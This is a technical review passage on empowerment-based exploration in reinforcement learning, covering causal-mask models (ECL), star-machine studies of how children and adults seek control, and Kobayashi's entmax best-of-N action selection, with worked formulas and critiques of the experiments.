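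The poster for *From Curiosity to Competence* summarises the hoped-for cycle as "Curiosity enables Competence, which unlocks more Curiosity." An agent that learns to cross the gap reaches new things to learn, and what it learns gives it more control. The experiments are consistent with this, but they don't isolate the effect of learning a representation, because the Dreamer agent also differs from the table-based one in what it sees, how long it trains, how it chooses actions and how it computes information gain. Running Dreamer with a frozen encoder, or using the same information-gain formula for both agents, would separate these causes.

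The grids are also very small tests of exploration, with three actions and a handful of hazards, and the empowerment score covers only the next step. With a longer horizon, the agent might have detected that the gap leads to a larger area. The study also doesn't test a bonus that competes with a sparse reward during training, because the agents explored without a task reward and later learned the task without an intrinsic one. Mantiuk and colleagues suggest trying richer worlds such as Crafter, an open-ended survival game, and adjusting the balance between curiosity and empowerment to the type of environment. To make that adjustment, an agent would first have to recognise whether its environment is random or merely unfamiliar, which the Dreamer version of information gain could not do.

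## Learning which actions cause what (2025)

The Dreamer agents predicted each part of the next state from everything they knew about the current one. Such a model can pick up accidental patterns. If a robot has only ever pushed a block while a marker lay beside it, the model may learn that the block moves only when the marker is there. The robot will then underestimate its control whenever the marker is somewhere else. In *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL*, Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent such errors with a model that learns which variables affect which others. They call the method Empowerment through Causal Learning (ECL) because empowerment is supposed to guide the agent to the data it needs.

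### A model with links removed

ECL treats the state as a list of variables, such as the positions of a gripper and of each object on a table. A dense model predicts every variable from all the others and the action. The causal model adds a mask, a table of zeros and ones that removes some of these inputs:

s′ᵢ = f( Mᵢ ⊙ s, Nᵢ ⊙ a, noise )

Here s′ᵢ is the next value of variable i, and Mᵢ and Nᵢ are its rows in the mask. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so a zero in either row removes the matching entry of the state s or the action a from the prediction's input.

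Cao and colleagues tested two ways of finding the mask. One checks whether variable j still helps predict variable i when the model has all the other variables as inputs, and deletes the link if the improvement in prediction is below a threshold. The other adds a small penalty for every link, so that only useful ones remain. If the threshold or penalty is too high, the agent loses weak but real links and misses some of the control it has. If it is too low, accidental links remain.

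Training has three stages:

1. The agent collects data, trains the dense model, finds a first mask, and learns to predict the task reward from the variables that the mask keeps.
2. It freezes the dynamics network. It then alternates between training an exploration policy and using that policy's data to correct the mask and the reward model.
3. It learns the task by planning with the causal model. It tries out many action sequences in the model, keeps the best, and samples new ones around them.

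### Where the agent explores

In the 2021 proposal, empowerment gain was the improvement in an agent's estimate over time. Cao and colleagues instead compare two models at the same moment:

gain(s) = E(s; causal model) − E(s; dense model)

They expect the causal model to show more control because irrelevant variables no longer blur its predictions. In practice, they train the exploration policy on only one part of this objective, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the dense model's prediction from the causal model's. Leaving out two entropy terms changes what the agent looks for.

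The curiosity reward in the third stage compares both models with reality:

r = D( p_env ‖ p_causal ) − D( p_env ‖ p_dense ) = average of [ log p_dense(s′ | s, a) − log p_causal(s′ | s, a) ]

The environment's randomness cancels out, so the agent needs only the next states it observes. The reward is positive where the dense model predicts better than the masked one, which suggests that the mask has removed a real link. Cao and colleagues add this reward to the task reward so that the agent does not rely too heavily on a mask that may be wrong. Random pixels produce no reward once both models predict them equally well, which avoids the noisy-television problem.

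The pairs of levers show how these quantities differ. In the table, the agent pulls both levers equally often, and all values are in bits.

| Levers | Causal model | Dense model | Gain in empowerment | Divergence used in stage 2 | Curiosity reward in stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Correct | Correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Working | Correct | Gives the right colour 80% | 0.72 | 0.32 | −0.32 |
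| Working | Link missing, so 50% for both colours | Gives the right colour 80% | −0.28 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Broken | Correct | Gives each lever its own colour 80% | −0.28 | 0.32 | −0.32 |

The divergence is 0.32 bits wherever the models disagree in this way, whether the mask is right or wrong and whether it reveals control or removes it. It is zero where the agent has full control and both models predict that. The exploration policy therefore seeks disagreement between two models, which is closer to the Disagreement bonus from the robot-arm experiments than to empowerment. That may be a sensible way to collect data for correcting a mask, because the agent goes where a link changes the prediction. But if the causal model improves as a result, the improvement may not be due to empowerment.

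### Better graphs, and an ablation that is missing

The basic tests used seven tasks across three kinds of environment, with four training runs per task. In the chemical environments, ten objects influence each other's colours through a hidden network, and the agent has to match a set of goal colours. The network is a chain, a "collider" in which several causes share an effect, or a "full" network with many links. In the second kind, a five-by-five grid, heavier objects can push lighter ones towards goals. In the third, a simulated robot arm has to reach, pick up and stack objects among irrelevant markers.

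Three causal baselines find links in the same two ways as ECL. CDL and GRADER use independence tests, and REG uses a penalty. The table gives F1 scores for the chemical networks. F1 combines the share of reported links that are real with the share of real links that the method finds, and a perfect score is 1.

| Network | ECL with tests | CDL | ECL with penalty | REG | GRADER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
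| Chain | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Collider | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Full | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

CDL already scored close to the maximum on the chain and the collider. On the full network, ECL with tests found 97% of the real links, compared with CDL's 92%, and was about equally precise. ECL with a penalty beat REG by a wider margin, finding 90% of the links compared with REG's 79%. GRADER had the best score on the full network.

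ECL with tests also earned the highest task rewards, most clearly with the robot arm. In further experiments on images with distracting video backgrounds, ECL earned higher rewards than IFactor, a causal method whose image encoder it borrowed.

It is less clear which part of ECL helped. When Cao and colleagues set the weight of the curiosity reward to zero in the chemical tasks, ECL got about as much reward as CDL. They take this as support for their way of learning the dynamics, but it also means that ECL's slightly better causal model didn't clearly increase reward in those tasks. ECL's advantage over CDL there came mainly from the curiosity reward, which isn't an empowerment term.

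Another ablation compared two exploration objectives on three simulated bodies that the agent controlled from images. Maximising the difference between the causal and dense models worked better than maximising empowerment under the causal model alone, though both worked well. Both objectives included empowerment. Cao and colleagues don't report results for a causal agent that explored at random in the second stage, or for a dense agent that maximised empowerment. Replacing the curiosity reward with a "causality" reward gave worse results, but the paper prints the same formula for both rewards, so it isn't clear what they tested.

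The chemical and grid tasks aren't sparse-reward problems either, because the agent is rewarded for each matching colour or for moving objects closer to their goals. A companion paper, *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2025), includes sparse-reward tasks and adds a causal empowerment term to the task policy's own objective.

### Three star machines

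People also have to work out what their actions cause. In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Yiu, Allen, Ginosar and Gopnik tested whether children and adults prefer machines that give them control. Their first study included 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults. Participants watched a narrator put stars into the large, medium and small slots of three machines, each of which turned the star into one of a new size:

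- One machine always made the same size, whichever slot the narrator used.
- One made a star to match the slot, so that a large slot gave a large star.
- One made stars of random sizes.

Yiu and colleagues describe the predictable machine as controllable but not variable, the matching machine as both, and the random machine as variable but not controllable. By the definition of empowerment, the choice of slot gives log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, on the matching machine and zero on the other two. A preference between the predictable and random machines must therefore come from something other than empowerment, such as wanting a reliable result.

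Participants saw only nine stars from each machine. With so little data, estimates from raw counts would average 0.44 bits of control for the random machine, even though it gives none. That is still far less than 1.58 bits.

Participants then had to make new things. When asked for an extra small star, 81% of adults and 46% of children chose the new extra small slot on the matching machine, compared with about 33% expected from guessing. They also applied the pattern to hats of three sizes, for which adults chose a suitable slot 87% of the time and children 56%. They applied it to brightness as well, and 69% of adults and 48% of children succeeded in making a dim light bulb. Both groups rarely used the random machine, although it could have produced most of these things by luck.

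Finally, participants chose a machine to keep, either for work ("to make new things") or for play. The table gives the percentage who chose each machine. Some values are calculated from the study's test statistics. The study prints 66.7% for adults who kept the random machine for work, but its test statistics show that the figure should be 6.7%.

| Machine | Children, work | Children, play | Adults, work | Adults, play |
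|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 49 | 31 | 75 | 59 |
| Always the same | 31 | 34 | 18 | 21 |
| Random | 20 | 35 | 7 | 20 |

Both groups preferred the matching machine for work. For play, adults still preferred it, but the children's choices were almost evenly spread. Play is the better test of whether people want control for its own sake, because the work question gives them a practical reason to want it. Yiu and colleagues suggest that children's greater interest in the random machine may reflect a sensitivity to information gain, or just noisier answers.

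A second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, combined control and randomness in each machine. On one machine the slot set the star's size while its brightness varied at random, and on the other the slot set brightness while size varied at random. This time participants put the stars in themselves. When the goal was to make things bigger, 73% of children and 80% of adults chose the machine that controlled size. When it was to make things brighter, 71% of children and 88% of adults chose the one that controlled brightness. Both machines offer 1.58 bits of empowerment, so participants could not have chosen between them on empowerment alone. They had to notice which feature they could control on each machine and choose the one that suited the goal.

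### From knowledge to control

Yiu and colleagues claim that an accurate causal model leads to empowerment and that empowerment leads to an accurate causal model. Gopnik had already made this claim in *Empowerment as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment* (2024). It rests on the interventionist account of causation, in which X causes Y if changing X from outside would change Y. Empowerment is similar in that it is above zero only if some change in the agent's action changes the probabilities of what follows.

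An agent that learns a correct model often discovers control it already had. The unlabelled switch offered 1 bit of potential empowerment even before the first trial, but an agent trying to turn the lamp on could only guess how to set the switch until a trial showed how it was wired.

Knowledge can also lead to new control. Gopnik's example is the gas pedal, whose invention created a link between a foot and a car's speed. A stick on the ground has no effect on a toy out of reach until a toddler picks it up and uses it. In such cases potential empowerment rises too, but only once someone has acted on the knowledge.

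The tides are a harder case for the claim, because even someone who can predict them exactly cannot control them. Yiu and colleagues reply that the moon causes the tides because moving the moon would change them, even though nobody can move it. This explains why the relation is causal, but empowerment counts only actions available to the agent.

Knowing the tides can still give a sailor more control over a boat. Suppose the boat can leave harbour only at high tide, and the sailor has to pick one of two departure times without knowing which is at high tide. An attempt to leave then fails half the time, and the choice between leaving and staying gives the sailor only 0.32 bits of empowerment. A tide table raises this to 1 bit. So an agent can gain empowerment by learning about something it can't influence, if that thing affects what its actions do. An equally accurate model of a distant star's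 brightness would add nothing, unless the sailor could use it to navigate.

### From control to knowledge

Mantiuk and colleagues' empowerment agent had control in its corner room and never learned about the area beyond. In *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026) show that even an agent with the highest possible empowerment can remain ignorant of some of its environment. They divide the state into variables that respond to the agent (such as the position of a sailor's boat), variables that don't respond but change what its actions do (such as the tide), and variables that do neither (such as the colour of the harbour lights). They prove that an agent can maximise empowerment with skills that ignore the last group. If it also learns the simplest representation that can identify its skills, it leaves those variables out.

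This helps an agent that would otherwise waste effort on noise. In simulations of a maze, a four-legged robot and a kitchen, changing a relevant variable altered the learned representation at least about a thousand times as much as changing an added noise variable. But a model that leaves out whatever doesn't matter for control is not an accurate model of the world. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that in some environments the representation also misses features that do matter for control. They leave open whether the representation is enough to recover the causal structure of the remaining features.

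Everyone in the star-machine studies saw the same amount of evidence for each slot, so those studies don't test whether seeking control improves a model. Dai and Gopnik (2025) come closest to testing this in *Understand Intrinsic Motivation in Causal Learning Through Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, which let about 40 adults in each of two experiments choose their own tests. In one experiment, participants combined coloured objects in a magic pot for up to ten minutes to discover a hidden rule, then predicted the results of new combinations. In the other, participants built objects from three features to find out which features set off a detector. The detector responded to the right combination 80% of the time and to others 20% of the time.

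Participants whose tests had higher empowerment learned more. For each standard deviation increase in empowerment, the odds of a correct answer were 1.41 times as high with the pot and 2.10 times as high with the detector. Information gain predicted accuracy only with the detector, where the odds were 1.66 times as high. But in the pot experiment, Dai and Gopnik based information gain on how often a participant had tried each combination, so it was closer to a novelty score. How evenly participants spread their tests did not predict accuracy in either experiment.

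These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way. Someone who has already worked out the rule knows which tests will have clear effects and may choose more of them. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by assigning one group high-empowerment tests and another group low-empowerment tests with the same information gain.

People may look for a model that is detailed enough to act on rather than the most accurate one. In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) let 70 adults choose how finely to measure the effects of their interventions in a task about linked flasks. Finer measurements distinguished more values but were noisier. Participants chose the medium level most often (43% of the time). Those who used it more achieved more goals, while those who used the finest level more achieved fewer. Empowerment was a better predictor than information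 gain of which flask and property participants changed.

### What an intervention adds

An agent that only watches can learn to predict an event without learning how to cause it. Suppose it rains half the time, and a driver has the windscreen wipers on in 90% of rainy moments and 10% of dry ones. An agent that learns from a recording of the wipers and the rain will find 0.53 bits of mutual information between them. If it treats the wipers as its own action, it will estimate its control over the weather at 0.53 bits. If the agent switched the wipers on and off at random instead, the mutual information would fall to zero, because its choices would no longer depend on the rain.

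More recordings would not correct this kind of model error, because it comes from a common cause that the model leaves out. ECL avoids the problem by assuming that the agent observes every relevant variable. Under that assumption and a few others, it can infer how one object affects another from ordinary transitions, without setting each object by hand.

Young children seem to treat actions differently from other events. In an experiment that Yiu and colleagues describe, two-year-olds saw a hand push a toy car into a block, which made a light go on. They later pushed the car into the block themselves to turn on the light. When they instead saw the car move on its own, they looked towards the light in expectation but did not push the car. Children begin to act on such predictions at about four.

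Even intervening can leave the causal structure unclear. For example, a lever might start a fan and light a lamp, either because the fan powers the lamp or because the lever is wired to each separately. The lever gives 1 bit of control in both cases, and pulling it doesn't reveal the wiring. An agent that could also stop the fan by hand would find out, because the lamp would go dark only if the fan powered it. With separate wires, the agent could also produce a third outcome, a lit lamp and a still fan, which would raise its empowerment to 1.58 bits. Gaining control of the fan thus allows a new experiment, which may show the agent that it can control more than it knew.

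In *DECHRL*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) build a learning method around this cycle for environments where actions take effect after a random delay. At first the agent controls only its basic actions. It varies them to discover which parts of the state they affect and how long the effects take, then trains policies to produce those effects, using an empowerment objective that allows for the delays. Once it can produce an effect, such as having wood in a simplified version of Minecraft, it can vary that effect in the next round. The agent repeats the cycle only until it has found a chain of effects that completes its task, so it may never learn about parts of the environment that the task doesn't need.

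## Choosing actions by empowerment at the moment of acting (2026)

Most of the task-learning agents described so far received empowerment as part of their reward. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (Kobayashi, 2026) removes it from the reward. The agent learns a policy for the task alone. At each training step, it samples 256 actions from that policy and uses a one-step empowerment score to pick one.

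### Why a bonus in the reward acts late

Kobayashi builds on SAC, the algorithm to which Leibfried and colleagues added an empowerment bonus. SAC learns a value function, which estimates the total future reward after each action, and shifts its policy towards actions with high values. A bonus in the reward affects behaviour only after the value function has learned it. If a designer raises the weight of the bonus halfway through training because the agent has stopped finding anything new, the learned values still reflect the old weight, and the agent behaves much as before until many updates have changed those values. This delay is a particular problem for the robots Kobayashi has in mind, which keep learning in a changing world and may need to explore more at some times than at others.

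The agent could instead learn a separate value function for the bonus and choose how to combine the two value functions when it acts. But the bonus keeps changing as the agent learns, so Kobayashi doubts that the bonus's value function would be accurate.

If the agent uses empowerment only to choose among sampled actions, a new setting takes effect at the next step. The task policy also has no incentive to stay in a high-empowerment state, because its reward doesn't include empowerment. And the agent doesn't store outdated bonuses, which Dai and colleagues had to recalculate for their robot arm. But the method needs an off-policy algorithm, such as SAC, that can learn about its policy from actions chosen in some other way.

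This score covers only the current step, so the agent cannot use it to plan ahead. A value function, by contrast, carries a bonus back from the place where the agent earns it to the steps that lead there. If a room full of working levers lies at the end of a twenty-step corridor, the score gives the agent no reason to walk towards it.

The score also measures something different from the one in the 2011 pendulum experiment. Jung and colleagues' agent also chose its torques at the moment of acting, but it rated each torque by the empowerment of the state it would lead to. Kobayashi's agent rates an action by how much its predicted outcome differs from the marginal model's prediction, which is that action's own term in the log-ratio form of empowerment. It therefore favors actions with unusual effects rather than actions that lead to places with many options. At a crossroads with four reliable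 exits, all equally likely under the policy, every exit scores 2 bits, so the agent has no preference.

### Best-of-N and its softmax version

Best-of-N sampling is best known from language models. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a way to match a model's output to human preferences without expensive retraining. The model generates N responses, and the method keeps the one with the highest score from a reward function. Kobayashi replaces the responses with actions and the reward function with the empowerment score.

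The number of candidates N determines how far the agent departs from its policy. With 256 candidates and no ties, the chosen action scores, on average, in the top 0.4% of the policy's actions. The divergence of the choice from the policy is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.19 nats for two candidates, 2.50 for 32 and 4.55 for 256. The policy still limits what the agent can try, because an action that the policy takes once in 10,000 times appears among 256 candidates only about 2.5% of the time.

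A designer could adjust exploration by changing N, but the computing time would change with it. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) measured this effect for a large robot policy that used a learned estimate of task value to pick among candidates. One step took 146 milliseconds with a single candidate, 1.59 times as long with eight, and 3.49 times as long with 32. The success rate was highest with 32, but only slightly above the rate with eight. Variable delays can make a robot unstable, so Kobayashi keeps N fixed and changes how the agent picks among the candidates.

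The softmax version picks candidate i at random with probability

P(i) = exp(βJᵢ) / Σ exp(βJⱼ), summed over all N candidates j

where J is the score. When β is zero, the agent simply follows its policy. As β grows, the choice approaches ordinary best-of-N, also called hard best-of-N.

This is one round of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm if β is 1, the scores are exact divergences, and there are many candidates. In that case, the agent moves from its task policy towards the action distribution that achieves maximum empowerment.

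The right β depends on the scale of the scores. With β = 1 and four candidates that score 1, 1, 2 and 4, the agent picks the top candidate 81% of the time. If all four scores were ten times smaller, it would pick that candidate only 30% of the time, and if they were ten times larger, it would almost always pick it. Empowerment can differ this much between states, so the same β could make the agent nearly ignore the scores in one state and almost always pick the top candidate in another.

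### The entmax version

Kobayashi first removes the scale. The agent divides each score by the mean score of the 256 candidates, so that 1, 1, 2 and 4 become 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2 whatever the original units were. (The paper's equation for β prints the mean itself, but its algorithm uses one over the mean, which is what removes the scale.)

The agent then applies entmax, a generalisation of softmax with a parameter α:

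P(i) = [ 1 + α(βJᵢ − λ) ]₊^(1/α)

Here β is one over the mean score, λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1, and the subscript + means that negative values count as zero. Softmax is the best way to get a high score when the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the agent's policy is limited. Entmax is the best way when the limit is instead on a related measure from Tsallis statistics, with parameter α.

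The table gives the probabilities for the four candidates after scaling.

| α | Candidate with score 4 | Candidate with score 2 | Each candidate with score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 27% | 25% | 24% |
| −0.5 | 40% | 23% | 18% |
| 0 (softmax) | 55% | 20% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 16% | 2% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The agent goes back to sampling from its policy as α falls towards minus infinity, and approaches hard best-of-N as α rises. A positive α rules out every candidate that scores too far below the best, whereas softmax never rules out a candidate completely.

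No general formula gives λ. The usual method is to repeatedly halve the range where it could lie, which takes a varying number of rounds. Kobayashi derives a narrower starting range. The agent tests the midpoint of this range, keeps the half that must contain λ, tests that half's outer end and midpoint, and then interpolates. This method always uses three tests. It took less than 0.1 milliseconds on a laptop and was more than four times as fast as repeated halving to a similar accuracy.

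Dividing by the mean gives candidates that score 0.001, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004 the same probabilities as candidates that score 1, 1, 2 and 4. The score therefore affects the agent's choice just as strongly where its actions hardly matter, and there the differences in score are more likely to come from model error. Kobayashi doesn't discuss this drawback. With a fixed β of 1, such small scores would have left the policy almost unchanged.

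The scaling can also make the agent take an action much more often than it would under the policy that maximizes empowerment. In the earlier example with one hundred equally likely actions, the odd action has a divergence of 4.6 nats, the others have 0.01, and the mean is 0.056. Dividing by the mean multiplies all scores by about 18. Even at α = 0, the agent takes the odd action whenever it is among the candidates, which is 92% of the time, while the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm settles on taking it 50% of the time. The marginal model would eventually learn that the odd outcome has become common, and the action's score would fall.

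### Two explanations of what the agent seeks

Kobayashi gives two interpretations of an agent that maximises empowerment. It may seek states where the outcome is uncertain but its own actions resolve much of that uncertainty. Alternatively, because of modelling errors, it may prefer "states where its intervention increases uncertainty (in order to learn correctly)". Most of the evidence so far suggested that an agent maximising empowerment avoids states where its actions have uncertain effects, so the second interpretation deserves a closer look.

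If the models are correct, knowing the action cannot increase uncertainty about the outcome on average, because H(S′ | A, s) is never larger than H(S′ | s). The outcome of a single action can still be less predictable than the marginal, for example when one action is a wild swing and the many others are gentle pushes. The inequality also holds for wrong models, as long as the marginal is the exact mixture of the transition model's predictions.

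Kobayashi's agent, like Massari and colleagues' agent, trains the two models as separate neural networks instead of computing that mixture. The transition model predicts a single Student's t-distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian. The marginal model predicts a mixture of ten such curves, since different actions may lead to different places. Kobayashi chose these forms because they are fast to evaluate, giving speed priority over accuracy. Nothing keeps the two networks consistent, so the transition model can be less certain than the marginal model about every action in a state. The models then imply that acting increases uncertainty.

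### How the score treats an uncertain prediction

Kobayashi doesn't connect the idea of seeking uncertainty to the details of the score. The analysis below is of the published formula and uses made-up cases, not experimental results.

Let p_e be the transition model's prediction, p_m the marginal model's, and

x = ln( p_e(s′ | s, a) / p_m(s′ | s) )

The average of x over outcomes s′ drawn from p_e is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that the score should measure. To avoid random fluctuations, the agent uses only one outcome, the mean of p_e. At a single outcome x can be negative, which would spoil the scaling. Scores of 1 and −1.2, for example, have a mean of −0.1, and dividing by it reverses their order. Kobayashi therefore uses a version of the divergence, proposed by Frank Nielsen, that is never negative:

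J = x + exp(−x) − 1

The term exp(−x) equals p_m / p_e. Its average over outcomes drawn from p_e is 1, because weighting p_m / p_e by p_e leaves p_m, which sums to 1. The added part, exp(−x) − 1, therefore averages to zero, and the average of J is the correct divergence. But at the mean alone, the added part is usually not zero, and J is then positive whether x is positive or negative.

The table shows the result for Gaussian predictions of one variable, all with the same centre. The spread is the standard deviation, and the other values are in nats.

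| Spread of p_e compared with p_m | x at the mean | Published score J | Full divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.10 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| One half | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Equal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Twice | −0.69 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Three times | −1.10 | 0.90 | 2.90 |

A transition model three times narrower than the marginal model scores 0.43, but one three times wider scores 0.90. An agent choosing between two actions with these predictions would favour the one whose outcome it was less sure of. The formula can therefore lead the agent to seek uncertainty, as Kobayashi suggests.

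Scoring actions by x alone, evaluated at the mean, would have ranked the uncertain action last. The full divergence would have given that action an even larger advantage than the published score does, because outcomes drawn from the wide prediction often land where the marginal model assigns very low probability. The bias toward uncertain actions therefore comes both from a marginal model that is too narrow for the transition model's predictions and from the term that keeps the score positive.

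The imbalance grows quickly with the number of variables. With five independent variables, the score is 4.5 if every prediction is a third as wide as the marginal, and 237 if every prediction is three times as wide. This is because the score grows linearly with x when x is large and positive, but exponentially as x becomes more negative. A simulated walking robot has many more than five variables, so one vague prediction could outweigh all the other candidates.

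### When the attraction to uncertainty helps

Suppose a robot has often pushed an object gently but seldom hard, so its predictions for hard pushes are widely spread. The marginal model mostly reflects the gentle pushes and is much narrower, so hard pushes score highly. The robot tries them and collects the missing data. As the spread of its predictions for hard pushes falls from three times that of the marginal model to the same, their score falls from 0.90 to 0. If hard pushes turn out to have precise effects, the score rises again, this time because the robot can control the outcome.

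In this case the formula has much the same effect as Jung and colleagues' deliberate optimism about unfamiliar actions, but here the effect is a by-product of keeping the score positive and is less dependable. The Gaussian processes in the pendulum experiment were designed to become less certain away from the data. A neural network like Kobayashi's learns the spread of its predictions from its errors on stored transitions, so it may predict the wrong outcome with great confidence for an action unlike any of those stored.

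The formula also would not make the agent try the unlabelled switch, because both models start with the same prediction for the lamp, so the score is zero. The attraction arises only when the agent is less certain about an action's outcome than about the outcome in general.

### When it misleads

An action with truly random effects can attract the agent even if both models are perfect. Suppose an agent uses two actions equally often, and both have the same average outcome, but one has a spread of 1 and the other a spread of 3. The correct marginal is the mixture of the two outcome distributions. The full divergence is 0.23 nats for the reliable action and 0.14 for the noisy one, but the published score is 0.07 for the reliable action and 0.31 for the noisy one. The score therefore favors the noisy action, even though trying it again would bring no information gain.

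The marginal model also learns from what the agent does, so the agent wouldn't choose the noisy action every time. As noisy outcomes fill the stored data, the marginal prediction widens and the noisy action's score falls. The two actions' scores become equal when the noisy action accounts for 68% of the data. With five independent variables that all behave this way, the scores become equal only at 98%. So in states with many variables, the agent could choose one noisy action nearly all the time.

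Unequal training can also mislead the agent. For example, two actions may have the same average outcome but predictions with spreads of 1 and 1.5. If the marginal model has a spread of 2, the actions score 0.19 and 0.04, and the agent prefers the more predictable one. If the marginal model has wrongly learned a spread of 0.5, they score 0.31 and 0.90, and the agent prefers the less predictable one, even though its knowledge of the two actions has not changed.

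An error that gives every candidate action the same score does no harm, because the agent compares only actions available in the same state. This is an advantage over a reward bonus, which would also draw the agent towards states with larger errors.

The safer marginal, the mixture of the transition model's own predictions, would be practical here because the agent already predicts the outcomes of 256 candidate actions. Comparing every outcome with every prediction would take 65,536 probability calculations per step instead of 512, but would need no second network. However, the noisy-action example used this kind of marginal, so the agent would also have to average the score over several outcomes instead of using only the mean.

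### CartPole and PointMass

Kobayashi first tested whether α shifts the balance between exploring and using what the agent has learned. The tests used two simple tasks from dm_control, a collection of simulated control problems. In CartPole, a pole starts out balanced and a cart has to keep it balanced. In PointMass, a small mass has to move from a random position to a goal. The nine settings were seven values of α from −2 to 2, ordinary sampling from the policy, and hard best-of-N. Each result combines 50 runs. The trained policy was evaluated without empowerment, so the selection rule could affect the results only through the data it had collected.

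Ordinary sampling tended to do best on CartPole, and hard best-of-N on PointMass. As α increased between these extremes, performance mostly fell on CartPole and rose on PointMass. At α = 0, which is softmax with the same scaling, the agent did well on CartPole but only moderately on PointMass.

So α controls how much the agent explores, at least on these two tasks. Kobayashi chose them because CartPole needs little exploration and the other task needs a lot, and made CartPole's episodes twice as long as usual to make the harm from unnecessary exploration easier to see. CartPole's reward is nominally sparse, but an agent that starts with a balanced pole receives it from the beginning, so it doesn't have to search for it.

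Choosing among sampled actions can have the same mixed effect on real tasks. *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a robot policy that improved over three rounds of reinforcement learning. Choosing the best of eight sampled actions by a learned estimate of task value reduced the first-round policy's average number of attempts from 8.5 to 4.9, but it made the second- and third-round policies worse. The report explains that sampling makes the robot explore more, which may harm a policy that is already close to its best. The robots did not use empowerment, so part of the pattern on CartPole may come from departing from a good policy, regardless of the score used to choose actions.

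### Three walking and running tasks

The harder tests were Cheetah (a simulated two-legged animal running), Walker (a two-legged figure running) and Quadruped (a four-legged robot walking). Kobayashi compared ordinary sampling, hard best-of-N, softmax (α fixed at 0) and the entmax version, with eight runs each. For entmax, the agent drew a new α between −2 and 2 for every episode. Values near the two ends were the most likely, and two thirds of the draws lie below −1 or above 1. The stored data therefore contain some episodes that follow the task policy closely and others that explore strongly.

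The results are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the runs, or four out of eight.

| Task | Best method | Result of the entmax version |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | Entmax | First, with little difference among the other three |
| Walker | Hard best-of-N | Second |
| Quadruped | Ordinary sampling | Faster progress early on, but not the best final result |

Softmax did poorly overall. A benchmark website lists returns for Verdun and colleagues' softmax method of 264.8 on Cheetah, 290.3 on Walker and 398.1 on Quadruped, in fourth place each time. The website doesn't identify the experiment, but the tasks and ranking match Kobayashi's. The reward in these tasks is at most 1 per step and episodes last 500 steps, so the maximum return is 500. If the figures are from that experiment, the best method's return on Quadruped was at most about a quarter higher than the worst method's.

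The entmax version was the most consistent of the four, but it performed best on only one of the three tasks, and ordinary sampling without empowerment performed best on another. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of entmax, because it was the only method that varied its behaviour between episodes. An agent that chose ordinary sampling or hard best-of-N with equal probability before each episode would collect a similar mixture of data. If that agent did equally well, the advantage would come from the mixture rather than from entmax itself.

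Kobayashi didn't test an agent that has the same empowerment score added to its reward, so the experiments show that choosing among sampled actions can work, but not that it works better or faster than a bonus. Like the earlier MuJoCo tests, the three tasks reward forward movement throughout, so they reveal little about tasks where rewards are hard to find.

Ordinary sampling is also a fairly strong baseline. Besides SAC's usual reward for varied actions, Kobayashi's version encourages exploration by giving extra value to states where the policy's actions don't vary much yet. The gains from empowerment might be larger with a less exploratory algorithm.

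### The measurement that is missing

None of the experiments measures the accuracy of the transition model or the marginal model. A higher return on PointMass or Cheetah could therefore mean that the agent chose actions whose effects it could control, or that it chose actions whose effects it couldn't predict and learned from them. A simpler possible explanation is that the score often picks the most forceful candidate, because strong torques usually change a robot's next state more than weak ones. Testing an agent that always picks the most forceful of its 256 candidates would show how much of the benefit comes from force alone.

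To test whether the agent seeks uncertainty in order to learn, an experimenter could use an environment with known transition probabilities and record x for every chosen action. A negative x means the agent was less certain about the outcome than the marginal model was. The experimenter would then compare the published score with a version that scores these actions as zero. If seeking uncertainty helps the agent learn, its prediction error on transitions it hasn't trained on should fall faster with the published score.

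The environment should also include one action with purely random effects and one rarely tried action with precise effects. An agent that is correcting its model should try both at first, then choose the random action less often while it continues to use the precise one. If it keeps returning to the random action, the score is rewarding noise. Repeating the test with a marginal computed from the candidates' own predictions would show how much of the behaviour comes from training the two models separately.

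## Estimating empowerment without a step-by-step transition model (2026)

Kobayashi's score covers a single step. To look a hundred steps ahead with the same kind of transition model, an agent would have to chain a hundred predictions, and the errors would accumulate. Garg and colleagues avoid this by learning directly where a skill takes the agent in the long run. Their method learns this from recordings of earlier behaviour, before the agent acts.

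### Where a skill leads

The recordings contain only transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. An unknown policy produced them, and they do not show which skill, if any, it was carrying out.

The method estimates the discounted state occupancy of each skill, pᶻ(s⁺ | s, a). This is the probability that an agent will be in state s⁺ at a random later moment if it takes action a in state s and then follows skill z. The moment is k steps ahead with probability (1 − γ)γᵏ. Garg and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so the moment is 99 steps ahead on average.

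An agent could measure the occupancy by running each skill many times, but recordings don't allow that. Instead, the method uses a relation between the occupancies of successive states:

pᶻ(s⁺ | s, a) = (1 − γ) · [1 if s⁺ = s, otherwise 0] + γ · average of pᶻ(s⁺ | s′)

The random moment is either now, with probability 1 − γ, or later, in which case the count can restart from the next state s′. Temporal-difference learning turns this into a training rule. For each recorded transition, the algorithm computes the right-hand side using its current estimate for s′ and moves its estimate for s towards the result.

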